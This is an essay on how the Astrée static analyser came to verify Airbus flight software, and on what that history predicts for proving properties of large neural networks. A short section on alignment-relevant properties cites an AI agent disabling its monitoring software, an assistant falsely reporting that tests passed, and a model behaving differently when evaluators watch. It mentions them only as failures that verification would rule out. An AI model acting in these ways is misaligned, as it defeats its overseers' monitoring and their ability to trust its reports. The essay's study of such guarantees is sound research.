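# What the history of program static analysis predicts for verifying large neural networks

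## What it means to prove something about a program or a network

Static program analysis derives facts about every run of a program from its text, without running it. Compilers use it to remove unnecessary checks, programmers use it to find bugs, and its strictest form produces proofs. The standard example of the strict form is Astrée, an analyser for C programs that its developers started from scratch in November 2001. According to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, two years later it proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors, which are operations that the programming language forbids or leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array.

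A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. Nobody writes it line by line; training sets the constants in that arithmetic, called parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Researchers have applied the methods of program analysis to networks, mostly to study local robustness, which means that the network's decision stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given one. This is a much narrower goal than AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Proofs about ordinary software also began with small programs and modest properties, so their history may offer some guide to how far proofs about networks will go.

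### Why no tool can decide every question

In *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell*, Patrick Cousot pictures each run of a program as a curve through time, and the errors as a forbidden zone that no curve should enter. Testing follows only some of the curves, but a proof has to cover all of them, and there are usually too many to follow one at a time. A program that reads just two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all would take nearly 600 years at a billion tests a second.

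So the proof has to come from reasoning about the program's text, but a theorem limits what such reasoning can establish. Suppose a tool could correctly determine, for every program, whether that program ever stops. Then someone could write a program that runs the tool on its own text, loops forever if the tool outputs "stops", and stops if the tool outputs "loops". The tool is wrong about this program either way, so no such tool exists.

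Other questions about programs are undecidable for the same reason. Suppose a tool could tell whether any given program squares its input. To find out whether some program A stops, we could write a new program that runs A and then returns the square of its own input. The new program squares its input exactly when A stops, so the tool would tell us whether A stops, which no tool can do for every program. Henry Gordon Rice proved more generally in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

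Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides a nontrivial property of program behavior for every program. It leaves open whether somebody can prove a particular program correct, or a thousand particular programs, but a general tool must sometimes be wrong, need human help, or fail to reach a verdict. Astrée belongs to the tradition that accepts sometimes failing to reach a verdict.

### Over-approximation and its price

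The theory behind that tradition is abstract interpretation. An analyser cannot compute the exact set of states a program can reach, so it uses a simpler, larger set that contains them all. If the larger set contains no forbidden states, the program cannot reach one. Such an analyser is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. It is not complete, because it may fail to reach a definite answer even with unlimited time.

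When the larger set touches the forbidden zone but the real set does not, the analyser raises a false alarm, warning of an error that cannot occur. According to École Normale Supérieure, general-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of a C program's basic operations. Even a 1% rate would leave 1,000 doubtful operations in a program with 100,000, and someone has to check each one. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) estimated in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* that a 5% rate on a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of manual proof.

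How many false alarms there are depends on the abstract domain, the family of simpler sets that the analyser computes with. The simplest useful domain is intervals, which store a minimum and a maximum for each variable. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example of what intervals lose. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie anywhere in [−1, 1], and compute

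y₁ = x₁ + x₂
y₂ = x₁ − x₂
z = y₁ + y₂

The x₂ terms cancel, so z = 2x₁, and z lies in [−2, 2]. An interval analysis correctly bounds y₁ and y₂ to [−2, 2] each. But it doesn't track how they are related, so it has to allow for both being 2 at once, and it gives [−4, 4] as the range of z. No run makes both equal 2, because y₁ is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then y₂ is 0.

Now suppose that z must never exceed 3. The requirement holds, but the interval analysis raises a false alarm. The same analysis could prove a limit of 5. A domain that stores each variable as a formula in x₁ and x₂ gets the exact range and proves both limits, but it uses more memory and arithmetic.

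The three lines could come from a C program or from a network, where they would be two layers with weights of 1 and −1. The loss of precision is the same in both cases. École Normale Supérieure gives the example of a program that sets a flag to record whether X is zero, and later divides by X only if the flag indicates that X is nonzero. An analyser that tracks the flag and X separately will warn of a division by zero, while Astrée stores the relation between them and raises no alarm.

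In *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, Urban (2025) writes a small network as a program and asks whether its first output always exceeds its second. Interval analysis puts the first output in [0, 10] and the second in [−4, 4]. These ranges overlap, so the analysis raises an alarm. A domain that keeps formulas narrows the ranges to [2, 8] and [−1, 1], which proves that the first output is always larger. When Urban adds another layer, the formula domain also raises a false alarm, which a third, richer domain removes.

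Depth can make the loss of precision much worse. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin fell back on intervals for part of a calculation, a four-layer network's lower bound was off by up to 5.64, and a six-layer network's by up to 792.

Blanchet and colleagues point out that for any finite class of programs, some abstract domain gives full precision. Someone has to find that domain, though, and it may be of little use outside that class. *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports that Astrée accepts a large class of C programs but cannot analyse most of them precisely and efficiently. Its developers added and refined domains until it raised no false alarms on one program family, a class of programs with shared structure.

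### The verification problem for networks

A network computes a function f from lists of n numbers to lists of m numbers. To verify it, choose a set X of admissible inputs and a property ψ of outputs, and decide whether

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

A single x in X for which ψ(f(x)) fails is a counterexample that refutes the claim. X and ψ together form the specification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for an aircraft collision-avoidance network. X contains the sensor readings that indicate another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and ψ holds when the network does not advise "clear of conflict".

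Local robustness is the special case in which X is a small ball around one input x₀. A classifier f is locally robust at x₀, with radius ε, if

for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀)),

where class picks out the highest-scoring label and ‖x − x₀‖ measures distance, often as the largest change to any one number in the input. For a colour image with 256 brightness levels, ε = 1/255 lets every value in the image move by one level.

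Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, explains that this property is used because it is generic. Nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does so correctly, but anyone can write down that small changes to an image should not change the answer. The weakness of this definition is that a network that answered "cat" to every image would satisfy it everywhere.

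Researchers test their verifiers against one another in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. One wrong answer therefore cancels fifteen correct ones, which is about right for tools meant to provide guarantees.

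Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle for plain feed-forward networks than for programs in general, because these networks have no loops and always stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that one could in principle check every input, since there are only 2ᴸ possible inputs of L bits. For a small colour image of 3,072 eight-bit values, L is 24,576, so checking them all is infeasible in practice. More efficient complete methods exist, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that their running time is exponential in the worst case.

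Language models are harder to prove things about. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers, the architecture behind these models, and asked whether a given transformer accepts any input at all. No algorithm can decide this for idealised encoders that take inputs of any length. Limiting the input length, or the number of bits in the arithmetic, makes the question decidable, but answering it still takes a great deal of computation. Melo and colleagues add that a model guaranteed to stop can lose that guarantee once someone runs it as an agent in an open-ended loop.

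Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws the strongest conclusion from results of this kind, that no algorithm can certify a truly general AI as persistently safe. His theorems concern a single procedure that must work for all systems, or a guarantee that must still hold after a system rewrites itself. He allows that one fixed system, at one moment, may be verifiable. A model with frozen parameters is such a system, and so was the A340 program that Astrée analyzed. Rice's theorem already applied to C programs in 2003, and the A340 proof still succeeded. Undecidability is therefore a poor guide for a forecast, and computing requirements and precision are probably better ones.

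### Properties that bear on alignment

An alignment-relevant property, in what follows, is a property of what a deployed model does across the situations it may meet that bears on whether it acts as its developers and users intend. For example:

- An agent with access to a company's computers never switches off the software that monitors it, whatever its instructions or the documents it reads may contain.
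- A coding assistant never reports that a test passed when the test log shows a failure.
- A model responds to a dangerous request in the same way whether or not the prompt suggests that evaluators are watching.

All three have the form "for all x in X", where X is enormous compared with a ball around one image. They differ in how easy ψ is to write down. A list of forbidden commands might cover much of the first. The second needs a definition of what counts as reporting something, and the third compares two runs of the model, whereas local robustness concerns one run at a time.

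Melo and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming a judge function that returns true or false for any input and output, and Gumbau Mezquita similarly assumes a set of acceptable behaviours. Albarghouthi, by contrast, thinks specification is harder than verification. Even the input set X is hard to specify. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the inputs a network will encounter in use usually have no precise mathematical definition, so people use small regions around the training examples instead.

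### The analogy, and a question that events can settle

Any forecast from the history of static analysis rests on matching its parts with parts of network verification. The usual matches are these:

| Program analysis | Network verification | What the pairing assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Line of code | Parameter | Difficulty grows with size in a comparable way |
| Run-time error | Local robustness | A generic property comes first and richer ones follow |
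| False alarm | "Unknown" answer | A better abstraction removes it at a bearable cost |
| Program family | Architecture with training method | Members share enough structure for a specialised verifier |

Each pairing is a hypothesis to test, and some already look weak. For example, parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. One VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark has networks of up to 67 million parameters with only two inputs. Another has image transformers of at most 76,000 parameters with 3,072 inputs, and its proposers had to reduce the number of layers and attention heads because such models are so hard to verify.

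The absence of run-time errors and local robustness are both easy to specify. Blanchet and colleagues could extract the correctness conditions for run-time errors automatically from the source code, and robustness requires little more than a choice of ε. But a proof that a program has no run-time errors covers every run, while a proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one input. A result of "unknown" corresponds to a false alarm only when the property holds. The property may also be violated, or the verifier may have reached its time limit.

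The forecasting question is whether, by 31 December 2031, anyone will publish a sound verifier's proof that a general-purpose language model in public use, with at least one billion parameters, has an alignment-relevant property. Four conditions make the answer objective.

1. The proof concerns the deployed parameters and not a smaller or simplified copy.
2. X is not just a collection of small balls around listed inputs. "Every prompt of up to 1,000 words" would qualify.
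3. The property constrains the model's own outputs. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that swaps any output the judge rejects for a harmless default, so that the whole system passes whatever the network does. A proof about such a filter may be well worth having, but it answers a different question.
4. A second team reruns the verification and gets the same result.

The size threshold is about seven times the 138 million parameters of the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026, and well below the size of the largest models in use. A "yes" would favour the view that networks are following the path of flight software. If the deadline passes with robustness proofs for billion-parameter models but nothing broader, that would favour the view that guarantees stay narrow. If the proofs that exist by then concern filters, permissions and other software around the model, the history of static analysis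 will have repeated itself mainly in the parts of the system that people still write as ordinary code.

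## How Astrée went from prototype to Airbus flight software

### An old theory and a new aeroplane

Astrée took two years to build, but its theory was about 25 years old by then. Patrick and Radhia Cousot presented abstract interpretation at a conference in Los Angeles in 1977, and its treatment of loops is the part most useful for flight software. *Static Analysis and Verification of Aerospace Software by Abstract Interpretation*, by Bertrane, Cousot and colleagues, describes Airbus programs in which one big loop runs every 10 milliseconds for up to ten hours. An analyser can't follow 3.6 million passes through the loop for every possible input, so it needs an invariant, which is a set of states that contains the starting state and that another pass through the loop never leaves.

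If a loop starts with x = 0 and repeatedly replaces x with 0.9x + 35, the upper bound on x is 35 after one pass, 66.5 after two and 94.85 after three, and it approaches 350 without reaching it. An analyser that followed the bound pass by pass would therefore never finish. The Cousots solved this problem with widening, in which the analyser replaces a bound that keeps moving with a larger one and checks whether that one holds. The simplest version jumps straight to infinity, which ends the search but often proves nothing. Blanchet and colleagues made Astrée try a list of increasing thresholds instead. If the list is 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the analyser first tries 100 and computes 0.9 × 100 + 35 = 125, so 100 is too small. It then tries 1,000, gets 935, and stops. This proves that x never exceeds 1,000, which is a loose bound but good enough if the only concern is overflow.

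In 2001 Airbus was planning a very large airliner. Mauborgne, one of Astrée's developers, writes in *ASTRÉE* that a big plane meant more control by software and therefore much bigger programs, and that the cost of testing them was becoming unmanageable. Cousot (2007) reports in *Vérification de l'absence d'erreurs à l'exécution dans des logiciels industriels critiques* that two successive versions of the A340's primary flight-control program had 130,000 and 250,000 lines, and the A380's had 1,000,000.

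None of the tools on the market suited Airbus. Bug finders are of little use on software with very few bugs left. Theorem provers required highly educated users and didn't support floating-point numbers, the rounded approximations to real numbers that flight software computes with. Airbus also had no formal specification for its programs. This made run-time errors an attractive target, because the C standard already defines most of them. In the European project Daedalus, Patrick Cousot argued that an analyser could be much more precise and efficient if its designers specialised it for one class of programs.

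Eight researchers at École Normale Supérieure began with a 10,000-line subset of avionics code that had one big loop, mostly global variables and no pointers. By June 2002, their analyser had proved it free of run-time errors. When they ran the same analyser on the A340's program, which had 132,000 lines and about 10,000 global variables, it raised 1,200 alarms.

### Why 5% would have been too many

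Engineers could in principle have checked those alarms by hand, but Blanchet and colleagues estimated that a 5% alarm rate would take several person-years of proof. The program contained about 100,000 operations that might go wrong, so that rate would mean about 5,000 alarms. Engineers would also have to do such work more than once, because Airbus maintains its planes for more than 20 years and regularly patches their software, and a patch can bring new alarms.

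In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, two Airbus engineers, Souyris and Delmas, point out a subtler danger. Suppose a program computes 1/X twice, and X might be zero. Astrée raises an alarm at the first division. Because a C program's behaviour is undefined after such an error, Astrée then considers only the runs in which X was not zero, so it raises no alarm at the second division. If an engineer wrongly dismisses the first alarm, there is no second warning. The proof therefore depends on engineers judging every alarm correctly, which is hard to believe when there are 5,000.

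Airbus's alternative to Astrée was a commercial analyser. Cousot reports that it ran for three and a half days on the A340 program and raised 4,200 alarms, about 4% of 100,000 operations. Airbus wanted a tool to reduce the cost of verification, but one that required years of error-prone manual proof would have increased it.

### The refinement loop

Blanchet and colleagues chose as their test case a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error. This was a clever choice, because it let them assume that practically every alarm was false and work on the analyser instead of arguing about the program. They repeated the same steps until few alarms were left:

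1. Run the analyser on the whole program.
2. Pick some alarms and trace each one backwards through the code, by hand, to the place where the analysis lost precision.
3. If the abstract domains can already express the missing fact, improve the calculation or the widening that missed it. If they can't, design a new domain.
4. Test the change on small examples, then on the full program.

The first kind of repair can be as simple as rewriting an expression. Suppose X lies in [0, 1] and the program computes X − 0.2X. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of X as unrelated and gives [−0.2, 1]. If the analyser first simplifies the expression to 0.8X, it gets the exact range, [0, 0.8].

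The clock domain, an early addition to Astrée, dealt with counters. The A340 program counts external events, and an interval analysis can't rule out that such a counter will overflow. But a counter can go up at most once per clock tick, and a flight has a limited number of ticks. The clock domain relates each variable to the number of ticks so far, which limits a counter to 3.6 million in a ten-hour flight. A 32-bit integer can hold about 2 billion, so the counter can't overflow.

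The loop converged because alarms come in clusters. One imprecise result early in the program makes everything computed from it imprecise, and code generators repeat the same pattern in many places, so a single repair typically removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms. By the 2003 paper, the count had fallen from 1,200 to 11, and to 3 on some versions of the program.

The resulting proof was far too large for a person to have written. The invariant for the main loop takes up a 4.5-megabyte text file and contains about 82,000 facts, nearly half of them about the sum or difference of two variables.

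### Octagons

Those facts about pairs come from the octagon domain, which Antoine Miné, one of the eight, had developed. For chosen pairs of variables, it stores limits of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. In two dimensions, these limits define a shape with at most eight sides, hence the name.

In *The ASTRÉE Analyzer*, Cousot, Cousot and colleagues use a rate limiter, code that stops a signal from changing too fast, to show what octagons add. The output Y follows an input X between −128 and 128 but changes by at most D per pass, where D is between 0 and 16. The program stores the previous output in S and the remaining distance, X − S, in R. If R is at least D, it sets Y to S + D.

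Interval analysis does not track the relationship between R and S, so it has to allow for both being large at once, and its upper bound on Y rises by 16 on every pass without limit. The octagon domain records that R + S lies in [−128, 128]. When R is at least D, it is also at least 0, so S is at most 128 and Y is at most 128 + 16 = 144. Widening then rounds the bound up, and Astrée ends with a range of ±261 for Y. The true range is ±128, but ±261 is enough to rule out an overflow.

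Octagons require less computation than more expressive domains, but the computing time still grows with the cube of the number of variables. A single octagon over all 10,000 variables would take on the order of 10¹² steps per update. Blanchet and colleagues therefore split the variables into small packs, using the program text to guess which ones belonged together. On the A340 program this gave 2,600 packs of about four variables each, of which only 400 improved the result. When the team reran the analysis with just those 400, the time fell from 1 hour 40 minutes to 40 minutes and the memory from 550 to 150 megabytes. They suggested finding the useful packs in a long overnight run and using only those the next day.

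Packs of Boolean (true-or-false) variables needed a stricter limit. The decision-tree domain, which relates these flags to the numbers they guard, can double in size with each added flag. Some packs reached 36 flags and performance became very bad, so the team experimented and settled on a cap of three, which worked well on this family of programs.

### A filter that no interval can hold

Control programs are full of digital filters, which smooth a signal by mixing each new input with earlier outputs. A second-order filter uses the last two outputs. Let X be the latest output, Y the one before it, and t the contribution of the new input, with t always between −1 and 1. One pass of a typical filter computes

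X_new = 1.5X − 0.7Y + t
Y_new = X

and both outputs start at 0. In reality X never gets beyond about 9.3 in either direction, whatever the inputs.

Interval analysis takes the worst case for each variable separately. Its bound on X after successive passes is 1, 2.5, 5.45, 10.9 and 21.2. After ten passes the bound is above 500, and on the 142nd it exceeds the largest single-precision number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Each pass takes 10 milliseconds, so the analysis predicts a possible overflow less than a second and a half after take-off.

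Widening can't find a finite stable interval, because none exists. If X and Y can each be anywhere in [−m, m], the next X can be as large as 1.5m + 0.7m + 1 = 2.2m + 1, which is bigger than m for every m. Even if a user supplies the true limit of 9.3, one pass of interval arithmetic raises it to 21.5. Cousot and colleagues conclude more generally that a user's assertion helps only if the analyser's domains can express a reason for it to stay true.

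The worst case for the interval is X = m with Y = −m, a corner of the square. To reach it, the output would have to swing from one extreme to the other in a single pass, which this filter can't do. A shape without corners works better. Define

Q = X² − 1.5XY + 0.7Y²

and ignore the input for a moment, so that t = 0. After one pass,

Q_new = X_new² − 1.5·X_new·X + 0.7X²
= X_new·(X_new − 1.5X) + 0.7X²
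= (1.5X − 0.7Y)·(−0.7Y) + 0.7X²
= 0.7Q

So without the input, each pass multiplies Q by exactly 0.7. The square root of Q behaves like a distance from the origin, and each pass multiplies it by √0.7, or about 0.837. The input adds at most 1 to this distance. A distance of at most r before the pass is therefore at most 0.837r + 1 afterwards, which is no more than r as long as r is at least 1/(1 − 0.837), or about 6.12. The states with √Q ≤ 6.12 form an ellipse that the filter never leaves, and no point in it has an X beyond ±13.8.

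Blanchet and colleagues state the result for any filter X_new = aX − bY + t with |t| ≤ T. If 0 < b < 1 and a² < 4b, a pass through the filter preserves

X² − aXY + bY² ≤ k whenever k ≥ (T / (1 − √b))².

The condition a² < 4b makes the curve a closed ellipse. Real programs round every result, so Astrée's version adds a small allowance for rounding error. Another rule covers the passes on which the program resets the filter. École Normale Supérieure publishes a sample filter with the same two constants, 1.5 and 0.7, but a larger and more complicated input. Astrée bounds the filter's output by ±1327.05.

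The team found the ellipse domain by looking at places where the analysis gave no information about some variables, and recognising a filter. They doubted that software could have done this, because automatic refinement methods of the time started from counterexamples. It would be hard to get from a finite list of points that leave a box to the idea of an ellipse, and harder still to get to the algorithms for computing with one. Once people had designed the domain, the analyser applied it everywhere, including in code that nobody had inspected. The A340 invariant contains 1,900 ellipse constraints.

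### What made the code tractable

Much of Astrée's success is due to the programs it analysed. Control engineers drew them as block diagrams, in a notation where all blocks run in step with one clock, and a code generator turned the diagrams into C. The generated code is a long sequence of instances of a few handwritten components, so a difficulty in the analysis is likely to recur hundreds of times, and one new abstract domain can resolve every occurrence.

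Several restrictions made the analysis easier still. The code had no recursion, so the analyser could treat each function call as if the function's text stood in its place. It also had no dynamic memory allocation, so the number of variables was fixed in advance. Each piece of code ran on a static schedule, and the only interrupt was the clock tick. Airbus could also state a range for each sensor input and a maximum flight time. The proof relies on those figures, and Bertrane and colleagues warn that Astrée assumes they are correct, so users have to check them with great care.

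The properties to be proved also made verification easier. Whether an array index is in bounds or a sum overflows depends on the range of a number, so intervals were enough to state everything that needed proving. The more elaborate domains only had to make the intervals tight enough for the proofs to succeed.

Generated code also had drawbacks. Where a human programmer would write one combined test, the generator stored the result of one test in a Boolean variable, did something else, and came back to it later. The number of global variables grew in proportion to the program's length, and leaving any part out caused false alarms. Airbus would not change the code or its libraries to suit the analyser, or share the diagrams with the researchers. So the restrictions on the code were ordinary practice for safety-critical software rather than changes made for Astrée. Without them, the refinement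 loop might well have stalled.

### The A340 and the A380

In November 2003, Astrée analyzed the A340 program without raising any alarms for the first time. École Normale Supérieure reports that the analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC and used 300 megabytes of memory. Cousot's slides list the same memory use but a running time of 40 minutes.

The A380 was a harder test because its software was still in development. The team started on it in January 2004, added what Cousot calls simple abstract domains, did some further tuning, and reached zero alarms in November, five months before the maiden flight. Bertrane and colleagues say the first family of programs took three years and the second about one. The second was more complex and its coding practices had changed, but it took less time because many of the domains could be reused.

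The published figures for the A380 don't agree. Cousot reports 1,000,000 lines, 34 hours and 8 gigabytes, while Mauborgne reports 700,000 lines and 6 hours. The program was growing and Astrée could by then use several processors, so the figures probably come from different versions and machines. Either way, the time and memory required stayed manageable. In 2005, Cousot and colleagues had reported zero false alarms on three programs. The largest had 5.7 times as many lines as the smallest and needed 15 times the analysis time and 3.7 times the memory. Time grew faster than program size, but far from exponentially.

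### How Airbus engineers did the last tuning

The tool's developers had done all of this work. Airbus needed its own engineers to be able to use the tool, and Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe how those engineers used it on a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took 6 hours, and the first produced 467 alarms.

The engineers worked backwards from an alarm about a possible overflow, writing down the range of each variable until they found where the ranges suddenly grew. The cause was a small component called SYNC. Its input lay between about −5,000 and 6,700, but the analysis gave its output a range 200 times as wide, and the output range of a second SYNC further along covered every number the machine could represent. The engineers copied the component into a tiny test program, which runs much faster than the whole, and tried the available options, but none helped. The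 tool's developers then found that Astrée was widening too often for this code and shipped a version with a new setting. With that setting, 327 alarms remained.

Many of those alarms came from a function that looks up values in a table and interpolates between neighbouring entries. It divides by the difference between entry i + 1 and entry i. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differ by more than 1, so the division is safe. But the analysis covered all possible values of i at once and didn't record that the two entries were neighbours, so it couldn't rule out a difference of zero.

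The engineers fixed this with trace partitioning. Normally, when a program branches, the analyser follows both branches and merges the results as soon as the branches meet. Trace partitioning delays the merge, so the analyser treats each case separately in the code that follows. It can also split on the values of a variable. Because this takes a lot of computation, Astrée does it only where someone requests it. The engineers added one instruction to start splitting on i and another to stop after the division. This removed the alarms in this function and many more downstream, leaving 11.

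Some of the 11 alarms were genuine. In one place the program checks that two hardware registers each hold at least 25, then reads them again to divide by their sum. Hardware can change a register between the two reads, so the sum could be zero. Another alarm was for a constant too large for its type. Most compilers would handle it as the programmer expected, but the C standard doesn't guarantee the result. The engineers eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

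So non-experts could finish the job with a little help from Astrée's developers. The engineers again ran out of options on a second program, which mostly reformats data and lies at the edge of the family Astrée was built for. The developers had to improve how two of the analyser's domains exchanged information. Delmas and Souyris concluded that any change to a program might make the analyser too imprecise, and that a supplier must be ready to add or improve domains when that happens.

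### A spacecraft and a commercial product

The next application shows that a program can be hard to analyse without being large. Between 2006 and 2008 the team analysed safety software for the Automated Transfer Vehicle, the European Space Agency's cargo craft for the space station. The program had 14,000 lines, about a tenth as many as the A340's, but it computed rotations with quaternions, a four-number representation that Astrée's existing domains could not handle. Once the designers had added new domains, Astrée analysed the program in under an hour with no false alarms. The team analysed a C version generated from a model rather than the operational software, which was in Ada.

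Airbus could not depend on a university laboratory for the lifetime of its planes. In 2008, École Normale Supérieure and its partners decided to sell the rights to develop and distribute Astrée to AbsInt, a German company that already made analysis tools for embedded software. The product went on sale in 2009, by which time it had 148 command-line parameters. AbsInt later added evidence packages for aviation certification, which is a separate requirement from the proof.

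| Program | Lines | Time | Memory | Alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avionics subset, June 2002 | 10,000 | not given | not given | 0 | Mauborgne |
| A340, mid-2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 40 min | 550 MB | 11 | Blanchet and colleagues |
| A340, November 2003 | 132,000 | 1 h 20 min | 300 MB | 0 | École Normale Supérieure |
| Control program, 2005 | 70,000 | 46 min | 599 MB | 0 | Cousot and colleagues |
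| Control program, 2005 | 226,000 | 3 h 57 min | 1.3 GB | 0 | Cousot and colleagues |
| Control program, 2005 | 400,000 | 11 h 48 min | 2.2 GB | 0 | Cousot and colleagues |
| A380, as of 2007 | 1,000,000 | 34 h | 8 GB | 0 (in November 2004) | Cousot |
| Airbus engineers' program | 200,000 | 6 h | not given | 467, then 0 | Delmas and Souyris |
| Transfer vehicle, 2006–2008 | 14,000 | under 1 h | not given | 0 | Bertrane and colleagues |

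### AstréeA and concurrent code

The flight-control programs do one thing at a time. Much other avionics software consists of several processes that share memory and interrupt one another, which makes it far harder to analyse. Two processes of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, and an error may occur in only a few of them.

Airbus supplied a typical example with 1.6 million lines and 15 processes. The researchers built a new analyser, later called AstréeA, on top of Astrée. It analyses each process on its own rather than enumerating the interleavings. It collects the values that the process might write to shared memory, then analyses the other processes assuming those values may turn up at any moment. It repeats this until no new values appear, which took at most four rounds.

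That made the analysis feasible but not precise. Bertrane and colleagues reported in 2010 that a reduced version of the program, with 5 processes and 100,000 lines, took 1 hour 40 minutes to analyse and gave about 100 alarms. The full program took 50 hours and gave around 12,000. According to *Static Analysis of Embedded Asynchronous Real-Time Software*, a project summary for ANR, France's research funding agency, the analyser could handle the whole program after four years, "albeit with many alarms". ANR contributed €517,939 to a 48-month project that started in December 2011 and aimed for zero false alarms.

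The team went back to the refinement loop. Miné's *AstréeA* describes the main changes. The first version kept only a range for each shared variable, while later ones also kept some relations between variables and some information about the order of events. The analyser also began to use the fact that the system runs on a single processor core and gives strict priority to more urgent processes, which rules out many interleavings. Some alarms were unrelated to concurrency and required new domains for patterns never seen in flight-control code. By about 2015, the number of alarms had fallen to around a thousand.

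The A340 and AstréeA projects started with similar densities of alarms, about 9 per thousand lines on the A340 program and 7 or 8 on the concurrent one. The A340 team removed 99% of theirs in roughly a year, while AstréeA's developers removed a little over 90% in about five. The method still worked on the harder class of programs, but progress was several times slower, and about a thousand alarms remained, whereas a proof requires zero. *Towards an Industrial Use of Sound Static Analysis* (Miné and Delmas, 2015) presented industrial use on concurrent avionics software as a goal. No one seems to have since published an analysis that brings the 1.6-million-line program to zero alarms.

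The techniques did reach the commercial tool. In *Taking Static Analysis to the Next Level*, Miné, Mauborgne and colleagues (2016) extended Astrée itself to concurrent C programs. The extended version covers all interleavings and also reports data races, in which two processes use the same memory without coordinating. A distributor's sheet for AbsInt's *Astrée* now lists support for both C and C++, and customers in aerospace, the car industry and nuclear energy. The customer list is good evidence that companies find the tool worth paying for, but the sheet gives no alarm counts, and an analyser can be very useful to a customer without ever reaching zero alarms.

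## The case that network verification will follow the same path

On the optimistic reading of Astrée's history, networks are now about where C programs were in 2001, and the same kind of work will lead to useful proofs about them. Urban and Miné (2021) draw this parallel explicitly in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*. Miné is one of the eight people who built Astrée. The review presents the use of formal methods in avionics as a "golden standard" for machine learning, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that networks will reach that standard.

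By 2021, aircraft makers were using Astrée together with several other tools. Frama-C proves that individual C functions satisfy written contracts, and solvers handle 95% of the proof steps automatically. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked correctness proof, ensures that the compiled program behaves like its C source. Both assume that the source has no run-time errors, which Astrée proves. Optimists can fairly say that richer proofs followed the simple ones, though these came from different methods rather than from extending Astrée, and engineers had to write the contracts.

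Other researchers rely on the parallel but put less weight on the history. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, treat network verification as a case of program verification because a network can be written as a program. Cordeiro and colleagues also treat networks as programs, but they report that existing software verifiers struggle with neural network code, and they propose better programming languages.

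Advocates of "guaranteed safe AI", which would give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees, mostly cite precedents other than static analysis. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites seL4, an operating-system kernel that took enormous effort to prove correct. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) cites bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

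### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case looks like this:

1. Sound analysis of large programs seemed too imprecise to be useful, and Astrée showed that it wasn't.
2. For any finite class of programs, theory guarantees an abstract domain that gives full precision.
3. Specialising an analyser for one program family is a practical way to find a good enough domain.
4. Networks are more uniform than C programs, so specialising should be easier.
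5. Safety-critical industries will pay for the work.

The premise that sound static analysis scaled to large programs is well supported. Blanchet and colleagues wrote in 2003 that general-purpose analysers typically left 5% to 15% of run-time checks unproved, which is acceptable for a compiler but too many for a proof. Their earlier experiment had covered programs of only a few thousand lines. Urban and Miné report that Astrée now handles a few million lines with very few false alarms. Size alone therefore doesn't rule out sound analysis, although one success on well-behaved code is limited evidence about other kinds of system.

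### What the existence theorem guarantees

The theoretical premise sounds stronger than it is. Cousot (2000), in *Partial Completeness of Abstract Fixpoint Checking*, works out what a domain must contain for an analysis to avoid false alarms. Let I be the set of states in which a program can start, S the set of safe states, and F(A) the set of states the program can reach in one step from A. The program is safe exactly when there is an invariant A such that

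I ⊆ A, F(A) ⊆ A and A ⊆ S.

Cousot proves that a terminating analysis will confirm a true specification exactly when the analysis's domain contains such an invariant. A domain with just two elements, the invariant and "any state at all", is enough.

For the loop that starts with x at 0 and repeatedly replaces x with 0.9x + 35, the domain's two elements could be "x is between 0 and 1,000" and "x could be anything". The starting value is in the range and each pass keeps x there, so the proof needs no search for thresholds. For a finite class of programs, a designer could build a domain from one invariant per program and the overlaps between those invariants.

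However, somebody must already know the invariants. For the A340 program, the designer would need the 4.5-megabyte invariant that Astrée computed with domains that took well over a year to develop. Cousot concludes that finding the right abstraction "always boils down to making a full correctness proof".

The same problem arises with networks. A state in a network is the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next, and the largest invariant contains every such list from which the remaining layers produce an acceptable output. Checking whether it contains all permitted inputs is the same as answering the original verification question.

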